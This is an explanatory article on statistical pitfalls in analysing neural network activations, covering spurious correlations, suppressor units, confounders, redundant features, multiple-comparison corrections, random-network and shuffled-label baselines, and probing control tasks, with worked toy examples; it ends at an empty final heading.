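# Spurious correlations and redundant features in statistical analysis of neural network activations

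## What does it mean to analyse all of a model's activations statistically?

Researchers use statistical analysis of activations to look for a concept inside a neural network. They run the network on many inputs, record the numbers that its internal parts output, and rank those parts by how closely the numbers follow a label, such as whether a sentence is true or false. The method takes little compute, and it always puts some parts at the top of the ranking, even if they have nothing to do with the concept.

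### Activations, neurons and directions

Most recent work of this kind concerns language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention part that moves information between token positions and a feedforward part that works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which the next layer reads.

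A neuron is one of the many small computations inside a feedforward part. In the simplest design, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at one token position and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The output is the neuron's activation. A neuron therefore has a separate activation at every token position of every input, so "the activation of neuron 500 in layer 12" refers to a specific number only when the text and position are also given.

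A unit is any single coordinate that an analysis scores, whether a neuron or a coordinate computed afterwards from many neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of units treated as one axis, such as unit 1 minus half of unit 2. A network may represent a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this text is French", in one unit or along a direction that runs through hundreds of them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason for starting with single neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes a single neuron more likely to have a meaning of its own. This reason does not apply to the coordinates of the residual stream.

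A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents the activations at one point in a model as a combination of a few units from many learned ones, called latents. Each latent has its own direction in activation space, and researchers can analyse its output in the same way as a neuron's.

### The table

Whatever the units are, the analysis works on a table with one row per input, one column per unit, and a column for the label. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) treats a neuron as the list of its activations over a dataset, which is one column of this table.

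The researcher chooses what each row of the data represents. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, used one row per token, with a label for whether the token was part of a location's name. This works when the concept applies to single words. Truth and language apply to a whole text, so researchers have to reduce the activations at many positions to one number per unit, usually their average or maximum. This can lose distinctions between units. Gurnee and colleagues point out that an average over a French sentence cannot separate a unit for French nouns from a unit for French verbs.

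Researchers make many decisions about a table of activations before they compute any statistic. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies hallucinations, the fluent but false answers that language models produce. It averages over the tokens that contain the answer, and separately over all the others, because filler such as "The answer is" would dilute the signal. Each response therefore has two rows in the table. The cells contain the size of each neuron's contribution relative to its layer's output, rather than its raw activation, because a neuron can have a high activation and still contribute almost nothing if its outgoing weights are small.

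### Three scoring rules on one small table

Take six statements about places, a label that is 1 for the true ones, and three units with invented activations.

| Statement | Label | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Rome is in Italy. | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Lima is south of Oslo. | 1 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Tokyo is in Brazil. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nairobi is in Peru. | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
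| Cairo is in Spain. | 0 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The simplest score is the difference in means, which is the average activation over the true statements minus the average over the false ones. Unit A averages 7 and 3, a difference of 4. Unit B averages 1.67 and 0.33, a difference of 1.33. Unit C averages 3 on both, a difference of 0. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, rank neurons by the size of this difference when the label has two values. The main advantage of this method is speed, since it requires only averaging and sorting.

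Correlation with the label sets the same difference against the total spread of the column. For a label with two values, the Pearson correlation is

r = ((m₁ − m₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p)),

where m₁ and m₀ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation of the column over all inputs, and p is the share of inputs with label 1. Half of the statements are true, so the square root equals 0.5. Unit A has a standard deviation of 3.16 and a correlation of 0.63. Unit B has a standard deviation of only 0.82 and a correlation of 0.82. Unit C stays at zero.

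The order of A and B has flipped because the difference in means depends on each unit's scale. Dividing every activation of unit A by ten reduces its difference to 0.4, below unit B's, but leaves its correlation unchanged. This matters in real networks. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of neurons differs strikingly from layer to layer, and they recommend rescaling every column to mean zero and standard deviation one before fitting a probe. After that step, the difference in means and the correlation produce the same ranking.

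The third rule uses a linear probe, a small model that predicts the label from all the columns at once:

predicted label = b + w_A × A + w_B × B + w_C × C.

A fitting procedure picks the weights that minimize the errors, and the researcher ranks the units by the size of their weights. In every row of the toy table, A minus C equals four times the label. Weights of 0.25 for A, 0 for B and −0.25 for C therefore predict all six labels without error, and no other weights do.

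| Unit | Difference in means | Correlation | Probe weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| B | 1.33 | 0.82 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

Unit C shares first place under the third rule although its activations are identical for true and false statements. Statisticians call such a column a suppressor. Unit A carries the truth signal mixed with some background signal, and unit C carries only the background, so the probe uses C to subtract the background from A. The construction follows a two-column example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025). *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a similar medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure shifts with age, so a good predictor will use age to correct the reading. Penalising the probe until most weights are zero does not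 guard against suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) explains that a sparse model may need the suppressor to perform at its best, and in the toy table A and C are the only pair of units that predicts every label.

A probe weight measures what a column adds to the prediction when all the other columns are available, while a correlation measures how strongly the column alone is related to the label. Both are legitimate measures, but the weight on unit C is not evidence that unit C represents truth. Correlation also has a weakness, since the scores 0.63 and 0 don't show that A and C together determine the label completely.

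In a real network, the rules for ranking units partly agree but are not interchangeable. Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings of the 768 units in a layer of multilingual BERT, an older language model, over 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. One ranking used differences in means and one used linear probe weights. The third added units greedily, according to how well a different probe, which assumes bell-shaped activations, performed with them. In all 156 combinations, the three top-100 lists had more units in common than the roughly 1.7 expected by chance, and the difference-in-means and linear-probe lists usually overlapped most. But when only a few units were allowed, the linear probe predicted better from the greedy list than from the list based on its own weights.

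### Why the table is so wide

Gemma 3 4B is a fairly small open model from Google. The Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* page lists 34 layers with 10,240 feedforward neurons each, or 348,160 columns in a dataset with one column per neuron. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, scanned all of these neurons with no more than 2,000 labelled samples per dataset, which gives at least 174 columns for every row. Other studies have a few hundred rows. The method produces this imbalance because one run of the model yields every column, while each further row needs a new input and a trustworthy label.

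SAEs add even more columns to the table. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, with widths of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and about a million at selected layers. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, so 256,000 latents at one site per layer give a table with more than eight million columns.

The toy table has more rows than columns, and only one set of probe weights fits it perfectly. A table with 2,000 rows and 348,160 columns generally has infinitely many perfect solutions, and the researcher's penalty on large weights determines which one the probe learns.

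Researchers analyse every column because nobody knows in advance which neurons represent a concept. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its predictions, but leaves no record of what each neuron came to do. Gao and colleagues hypothesised that a small subset of a model's millions of neurons behaves differently when the model hallucinates, but that hypothesis doesn't indicate which layers to examine. Results on other concepts don't help much either. Across seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers often spread a feature over a combination of neurons, each of which also responds to unrelated things, while middle layers contained neurons that seemed to represent a single feature, such as whether a text is Python code. A researcher who inspected only one region would miss whatever the model represents elsewhere, and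 there are too many neurons to inspect them all by eye.

Most analyses score units one at a time because a model this size has too many combinations to test. A concept might be represented by a pair of neurons that only work together, as A and C do in the toy table, but Gemma 3 4B has about 60 billion pairs of neurons and far more groups of three or more. Antverg and Belinkov note that finding the best subset of a given size is computationally intractable in general, and that every practical ranking is an approximation.

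### Chance, confounders and redundancy

A unit can reach the top of the ranking for three reasons other than being *the* unit for the concept. The first two are spurious associations between the unit and the label, which arise by accident or through some other property of the inputs. The third is redundancy, which can occur even when the association is genuine.

A chance association occurs when the noise in a column happens to match the labels in the table. With six rows, three true and three false, a unit whose output has nothing to do with the statements still has a one in twenty chance of ranking all the true statements above all the false ones, because there are twenty ways to choose three rows out of six. Testing the unit on new statements would normally reveal the coincidence.

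They would not expose a confounder, a property that varies together with the label in the dataset and also affects the activations. Unit B has the highest correlation in the toy table. Its activation equals the number of European place names in each statement, and the true statements contain more of them than the false ones. The unit tracks Europe reliably, so its correlation with the label is not due to noise. Adding a thousand statements written in the same way would make that correlation look better supported without removing the confounder. The remedy is to write different statements.

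Redundancy means that several units carry the same information about the label. If a fourth unit had the same activations as unit A in all six rows, it would have the same difference in means and the same correlation, and moving any part of A's weight in the probe to the fourth unit would not change the predictions. Either unit would be a good predictor of the label, but a researcher who reported unit A as the place where the network represents truth would have picked one of two equal candidates. More data could not distinguish the two units if their activations matched on every input.

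## How many associations appear by chance?

A p-value is the probability that a unit with no relation to the label would show an association at least as strong as the one observed. In the toy table, such a unit had a one in twenty chance of ranking every true statement above every false one, so a unit that does this has a p-value of 0.05. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as a finding. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons, so a researcher who scans all of them for a concept the model does not represent should expect about 17,400 findings, one twentieth of the total.

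That average holds whether or not the neurons are correlated with one another, but correlation changes the spread around it. If neurons come in groups that share their noise, whole groups cross the threshold together, and the number of false findings may vary widely from one dataset to the next.

Looking only at the strongest associations does not help much when inputs are scarce. With n independent inputs, chance correlations have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.058 for 300 inputs. Most unrelated units therefore have correlations between −0.12 and 0.12. But among 348,160 unrelated units, on average one will have a correlation stronger than 0.27, positive or negative, because 0.27 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 1/348,160. With 2,000 inputs, this threshold falls to 0.10.

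Searching for combinations of neurons greatly increases the number of chance associations. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) tests every directed link among 80 neurons, for a total of 6,320 tests and about 316 expected false discoveries at a significance threshold of 0.05. Gemma 3 4B has roughly 60 billion pairs of neurons, so testing them all at the same threshold would produce about three billion false discoveries.

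### The dead salmon

Neuroscience had this problem first. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates brain activity from blood oxygen in small cubes called voxels, with up to 130,000 per image. The usual analysis tests each voxel separately for an association with what the subject was seeing. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it which emotion each person must be feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest.

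At p below 0.001, a stricter threshold than 0.05, 16 of the 8,064 voxels in the search volume were significant, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight would be significant by chance alone. The researchers had smoothed the images, as is standard, so neighbouring voxels shared noise and false positives tended to clump together. Ignoring isolated voxels, a common safeguard at the time, does not remove these clumps. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests with either of two methods, no voxel remained significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

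In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted how many fMRI studies corrected for multiple tests. Of the 260 relevant studies that *NeuroImage* published in 2008, 74 percent did. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 did.

Correction became more common after the salmon study, but how much the study contributed is unknown. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* reports the researchers' own estimate that the share of uncorrected papers fell from 25–40 percent to 10 percent by the time the study won an Ig Nobel Prize in 2012. Improbable Research's *Statistics lessons from a dead salmon* (2025) cautions that this could be a coincidence. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found corrected statistics in 95.6 percent of 388 papers from 2017. However, most of those papers tested clusters of voxels, which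 requires a preliminary threshold to define the clusters, and about half of the cluster-based papers used a more lenient threshold than the recommended 0.001 or did not report one. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia* judged that most voxel-by-voxel analyses in research on language recovery after stroke lacked an appropriate correction.

People outside the field often cite the salmon study as proof that fMRI does not work. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, blame the salmon paper's only image, which shows the active voxels before correction, with no matching image of the result after correction. The original data are lost, so they scanned another dead fish and again found clusters before correction and none after. They also warn that a cluster of pure noise can survive correction, because correction limits the rate of false positives without eliminating them.

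### Two ways to correct

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 348,160 neurons, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is then each unrelated neuron's chance of passing. The chance of at least one such false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is at most the sum of these chances, or 0.05. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses this correction for associations between neurons and concepts in models of tabular data.

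The price of the correction depends on the number of inputs:

| Independent inputs | Correlation that one unrelated neuron exceeds on average | Correlation needed after Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

With 300 inputs, a neuron with a true correlation of 0.2 will usually fail the test. A researcher can accept that when naming a single neuron, but the test is too strict for listing candidates for further experiments, where a few wrong entries do little harm.

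The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits the second purpose. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings. With ten units and a target rate of 0.05, the researcher sorts the units' p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank a limit equal to the rank divided by ten, times 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Limit for this rank | Bonferroni (limit 0.005) | Benjamini-Hochberg |
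|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | keep | keep |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | keep | keep |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | reject | keep |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.020 | reject | keep |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | reject | keep |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | reject | reject |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | reject | reject |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.040 | reject | reject |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.045 | reject | reject |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | reject | reject |

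The researcher then finds the last rank whose p-value is within its limit, which here is rank 5, with a p-value of 0.024 and a limit of 0.025. The researcher keeps that unit and every unit ranked above it, including rank 4, even though rank 4's p-value of 0.023 is over its limit.

If all ten units were unrelated to the label, an average of 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 of them would pass a cutoff of 0.024. Five units passed, so the estimated share of false positives among them is 0.24/5, or 4.8 percent. Moving the cutoff up to 0.041 adds a sixth unit but raises the estimate to 6.8 percent, which is too high. Without correction, the researcher would have kept all six.

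Both corrections require counting every test that was run. Someone who scans the neurons under three ways of averaging over tokens and reports only the best result has run three times 348,160 tests. For this reason, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* asks researchers to disclose every variable they measured.

### What correlated units do to the corrections

The Bonferroni correction is valid however the neurons are correlated, because the probability of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities. But it is stricter than necessary when neurons are redundant. If the neurons came in groups of ten identical copies, there would be only 34,816 different tests, and the correct p-value threshold would be ten times higher. With 300 inputs, this would lower the required correlation only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.27.

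The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for tests with a particular kind of positive dependence, in which a small p-value for one unrelated unit makes small p-values elsewhere more likely. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds under any dependence. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This divisor is 2.9 for ten tests and 13.3 for 348,160 tests. With a divisor of 2.9, only the first unit in the table would survive.

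The effect of this choice varies by dataset. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026), a reinforcement-learning study with deliberately coupled variables, measured a false share of 0.087 under Benjamini-Hochberg at a target of 0.05, and of zero under the stricter variant. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) assumed positive dependence without proving it, and only 254 of its 2,707 discoveries survived when it dropped the assumption. The drop is partly due to coarse p-values. The smallest possible value was 2/256, so in each family of 45 tests the stricter variant could reject nothing unless at least 31 tests reached that minimum. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) found almost no difference between corrections because several orders of magnitude separated the p-values it accepted from those it rejected, a gap large enough to make the dependence assumption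 unnecessary.

Redundancy affects Benjamini-Hochberg in another way, even when the guarantee holds, because the procedure counts units rather than distinct signals. If 500 neurons carry one genuine signal, they fill the first 500 ranks and raise the p-value limit for every neuron ranked after them. With a 5 percent false share, about 26 unrelated neurons can then pass, though they would have been much less likely to pass without the 500. A researcher who merges the redundant neurons into a single finding is left with one real result and about 26 false ones.

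### Choosing and measuring on the same data

A correction for multiple comparisons determines which units are listed but does not adjust their reported correlations. With 300 inputs and the Bonferroni threshold, a neuron with a true correlation of 0.2 is listed only if noise raises its measured correlation to 0.30 or more, so its reported correlation is always too high.

The inflation gets much worse when a researcher combines the selected units. For example, a researcher might start with 348,160 columns of pure noise and 300 inputs, pick the 100 columns most strongly correlated with the label, flip the signs of the negatively correlated ones, and average them all on a common scale. Each selected column then correlates with the label at about 0.22, but their average correlates at about 0.9, because averaging largely cancels the columns' noise but not their chance match with the label. On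 new inputs, the average's expected correlation with the label is zero.

In 2009, Vul and colleagues found this error in many brain-imaging studies. *What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States* recounts that the studies averaged only the voxels whose correlation with a personality or emotion measure passed some criterion, then reported the correlation of that average. Bennett and colleagues treat this circular selection as a separate problem from multiple testing, with its own remedy. Researchers can select units on one half of the data, even with a lenient threshold, and measure them on the other half. If 20 units pass, the second half involves only 20 tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. The remedy fails if researchers also use the second half to decide which layer to use or how many units to keep.

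### Counting tokens as if they were texts

Three hundred texts of 100 tokens each give 30,000 rows of activations. If the label applies to the whole text, as a truth label does, these rows are not independent, because tokens from one text share its topic, style and label. If a unit happens to respond to the topic of one true statement, the analysis counts that coincidence 100 times as evidence that the unit responds to truth.

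If a share ρ of a unit's variance lies between texts and each text has k tokens, the 30,000 rows are worth only about

30,000 / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones for this purpose. With a ρ of just 0.1 the divisor is 10.9, and the table is worth about 2,750 rows. An ordinary significance test run on 30,000 rows doesn't know this, and its p-values are far too small. Bonferroni inherits the mistake. The threshold of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ should admit one false neuron in every twenty analyses, but here about 11 percent of unrelated neurons would pass, or roughly 39,000 in a single one. In the extreme case, where a unit has the same activation throughout a text, the rows are worth 300 and about 60 percent of unrelated units pass.

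Averaging each text's activations into one row avoids the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) did this for 300 film reviews run through a language model with random weights. It still found components that correlated with sentiment at p below 0.05, because it deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests. Researchers who need one row per token have to keep all the tokens of a text on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the probe is tested on texts it was trained on.

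### Why a probe can fit any labels

A probe is more exposed to the multiple-testing problem than separate tests of each unit, even though it produces no list of p-values, because with enough units it can fit meaningless labels perfectly. With 300 inputs, at least 300 units, and no row of activations that is a weighted combination of the others, some set of weights will reproduce any set of labels exactly, including labels from coin tosses.

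Cover's theorem says how this builds up. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states it as a count. For m inputs described by n units, the number of labellings that a linear probe without a constant term can separate perfectly is

2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The inputs must be in general position, which means that no n or fewer of them are linearly dependent. Four inputs have 16 possible labellings. Two units can separate 8 of them, three units 14, and four units all 16. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives the same result as a probability for random labels. That probability is one half when there are twice as many inputs as units, and it reaches one when there are as many units as inputs. A single layer of Gemma 3 4B, with 10,240 neurons, can therefore fit any labelling of 2,000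 inputs in general position.

Perfect accuracy on the training inputs is then no evidence of a real association, so probes need to be tested on inputs that were not used to fit them. Cavus and colleagues tested their probes on held-out samples and measured the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen case of one class above one of the other. A probe that had only memorised its training labels would get about 0.5. For Gemma 3 4B, this was 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on general trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches. The first two scores are hard to attribute to luck, but they describe the probe as a whole and do not show that each neuron in it is informative. A confounder present in both the training and held-out data could also produce high scores.

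### Testing latents against artificial copies

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses false discoveries among SAE latents by comparing each latent with an artificial copy, called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the original latents do, and each copy has the same correlations with the other latents as its original does. The procedure makes the copies without using the labels, so if a copy helps predict the label beyond what the originals provide, it does so by chance.

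With X as the table of centred activations and Σ as its covariance matrix, the copies are

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + noise,

where the noise is random with covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S, and S is a diagonal matrix with the same number s in every diagonal position. The covariance between a latent and its own copy is the latent's variance minus s. A large s therefore makes the copy clearly different from the original, which the method needs.

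Enkhbayar then fitted one sparse probe to the originals and the copies together and scored each latent by the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. A latent that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose this contest as to win it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. The method picks the lowest cutoff t for which

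(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t)

does not exceed the target false discovery rate.

The experiment used layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Enkhbayar tested the 512 SAE latents with the highest average activation, out of 32,768. At a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the procedure selected 129. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the tested latents carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious. The test does not establish the claim about the rest, because a latent can also miss the cutoff when its signal is weak or when another latent carries the same signal. The target rate is also an average over repetitions of the procedure, so more than 10 percent of these 129 could be false.

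The guarantee depends on knowing how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated them with a bell-shaped distribution, although SAE latents are built to be zero on most inputs. The covariance matrix also requires more inputs than latents, so Enkhbayar did not test the other 32,256 latents. As supporting evidence, the paper cites 77.4 percent accuracy on the training data. Its main text attributes this figure to the probe with all 1,024 columns, originals and copies. A least-squares probe fitted to 1,024 columns of noise and 4,096 random labels would already get about 72 percent of its training labels right.

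Near-duplicate latents are a harder problem, and Enkhbayar did not test how the method handles them. The procedure sets s to at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, and two latents with nearly identical activations push that eigenvalue towards zero. A small constant added for numerical stability keeps s from falling below 0.004. At that value, a latent with a variance of 1 has a correlation of about 0.996 with its own copy. The probe can then hardly distinguish any of the 512 latents from its copy, so the method misses real signals.

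Better copies would not solve the problem entirely, because the method tests whether a latent adds information when all the others are available. Unit C in the toy table therefore counts as real, since it improves the prediction once unit A is included. If two identical latents both follow the label perfectly, neither counts as real, because neither adds anything to the other, and the method has no reason to select either one.

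## What does the same analysis find in an untrained network or with random labels?

Corrections for chance remove associations that would disappear on new inputs, but they leave real associations that are unrelated to what the network learned. A network with random weights has many of these.

A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. Suppose an untrained model has the random embeddings (1, 0) for "excellent" and (0, 1) for "terrible". A layer with random weights might turn them into (0.3, 0.8) and (−1.2, 0.5). A nonlinear function then replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives (0.3, 0.8) and (0, 0.5). The first unit outputs 0.3 for "excellent" and 0 for "terrible". Since "excellent" is more common in positive film reviews, this unit's output correlates with sentiment, although the network has never been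 trained.

The correlation will appear again on new reviews, and with enough of them it will remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. For 2,000 inputs and all the neurons of Gemma 3 4B, the Bonferroni correction required a correlation of 0.12. A unit in a random network with a true correlation of 0.2 would nearly always exceed that threshold.

A null model is a version of the network or the labels from which the researcher has removed what they are looking for. Analysing it in the same way shows how much of a result would have appeared anyway. In the film-review experiment from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the units were principal components of a fully randomised BERT, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. A simple probe on the same network also predicted sentiment with some success on held-out reviews. The paper calls this the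 easy case, because correcting for multiple tests should remove the individual correlations. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with guessing but no larger than a random network would produce.

### Testing against random networks

To detect the harder cases, a researcher gives the network new random weights B times and runs the whole analysis on each version. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

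If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the trained network too. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of itself and B random networks, so the test is valid for any B.

The number of random networks limits how small p can get. With 20 networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just low enough for a single test at the 0.05 level. With 100, it is 1/101, or 0.0099. Testing each of the 12 layers in the base version of BERT at that level, with a Bonferroni correction, requires at least 239 random networks.

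Testing every neuron of Gemma 3 4B this way would require almost seven million random networks. It would also make little sense, because neuron 500 of the trained network has no counterpart in a network with different weights. A researcher can instead compare the best neuron score in the trained network with the best in each random network. This is a single test, but it only supports a claim about the network as a whole.

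### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran three such tests, each with 100 random networks. For sentiment, it averaged the activations of each layer of pretrained BERT over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe per layer. The probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. Their success against guessing is therefore no evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment. The result is also only weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about it, since the gap over the random networks grew in the later layers and a larger test might have detected it.

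The next test used part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb, for the tokens of 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and only those layers did significantly better than the random networks. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the other layers lack the information. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so much of the information is already in the embeddings, and random layers pass it on. The comparison measures what the trained layers add beyond this.

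In the third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, as it processed the places' names. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers after them had random weights. Probes were scored by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that their predictions account for. The embeddings alone reached about 0.45. With random layers, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers scored slightly higher than the random ones, and clearly higher by the end.

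The paper puts the final gap at about 25 standard deviations, measured by the spread among the random networks. That spread may be small because the networks all share the same embeddings. The gain in R² is much more modest. A researcher who compared the last layer only with guessing would have credited the layers with geographic information that was already in the embeddings. The embeddings were also trained, so the model learned the information behind the 0.45, but the layers did not compute it.

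### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test keeps the network fixed and shuffles the labels. In the toy table of six statements, there are 20 ways to label three as true. The real labels give unit A a difference in means of 4. Only one other labelling gives a difference at least as large. It labels the statements about Rome, Lima and Cairo as true and gives 5.33. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. Larger tables have too many labellings to try, so researchers draw B random shuffles and use the same formula as for random networks.

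Shuffling the labels takes little compute because it reuses the recorded activations, and it leaves the correlations between units intact. A researcher can record the highest score among all units after each shuffle, then keep only the units whose scores with the true labels exceed, say, 95 percent of these highest scores. This controls the family-wise error rate without being too strict when many units are redundant, as a Bonferroni correction would be.

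But shuffling the labels only guards against correlations that arise by chance. With enough statements, unit B, which counts European place names, would still pass this test, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and those names. A unit in a random network that responds to "excellent" would pass for the same reason.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used shuffled targets as a baseline for probes of geographical knowledge. For numerical targets, it reports one minus the ratio of the probe's error to its error on shuffled targets. A probe with an average error of 600 km, against 2,000 km after shuffling, would score 0.7. The study averaged the baseline over 10 shuffles, which is reasonable, but 10 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

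### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the practice of giving probes labels that are deliberately meaningless but have a structure of their own. Researchers were already comparing trained networks with random ones, but Hewitt and Liang were concerned that the probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example that a probe can label "walk" a verb by recognising the word, without any information about its role in the sentence.

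A control task assigns a random label to each word in the vocabulary and uses that label wherever the word occurs. Take the sentences "The dogs walk" and "The walk ended":

| Token | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | verb |
| dogs | noun | verb |
| walk | verb | determiner |
| The | determiner | verb |
| walk | noun | determiner |
| ended | verb | noun |

A probe that uses only word identity can get all six control tags right but at most five of the six real tags, because it has to give "walk" the same tag both times. A probe that uses only grammatical roles can get all six real tags right but at most four control tags, because "dogs" and the second "walk" are both nouns but have different control tags, and the two verbs also have different control tags.

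Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. It is −17 percentage points for the word-recognising probe and 33 for the role-reading probe. With a real vocabulary, the role-reading probe would do far worse on the control task, because thousands of nouns would have unrelated control tags.

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, an older language model, using 45 part-of-speech tags. They compared linear probes with probes that had a hidden layer of 10 or 1,000 units. They also tested an untrained network that took ELMo's trained word embeddings as input.

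| Probe | Activations | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer, 1,000 units | ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer, 10 units | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

All five probes score within one percentage point of each other on the real task, but their selectivity varies widely. The large hidden layer barely improves accuracy on the real task but makes the probe much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang argue that ELMo's second layer did learn about parts of speech, even though it barely beats the untrained network on accuracy. Words are harder to recognise from the second layer, so they reason that a probe that still reaches 96.6 percent must be using something other than word identity.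 They infer this from the control score, which does not directly measure what the probe used on the real task.

Control tasks can also help evaluate rankings of units. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained one probe on all 9,984 neurons of BERT and another on the 400 that ranked highest for part of speech. Accuracy stayed at about 96 percent, while selectivity rose from 14.5 to 31.7, which they take as support for their selection of neurons. However, a probe trained on fewer neurons can memorise less, regardless of which neurons they are, so the fair comparison for selectivity would be with 400 neurons chosen at random.

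*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its method prompts the language model for the label instead of fitting a separate classifier. On random part-of-speech labels, it reached 74.5 percent accuracy, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Under the usual interpretation, this small gap made it the least selective method in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. A control label depends only on the word, and the activations contain information about which word it is, so the control score reflects the network as well as the probe. This makes it risky to compare selectivity across different networks or methods.

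### Choosing a null

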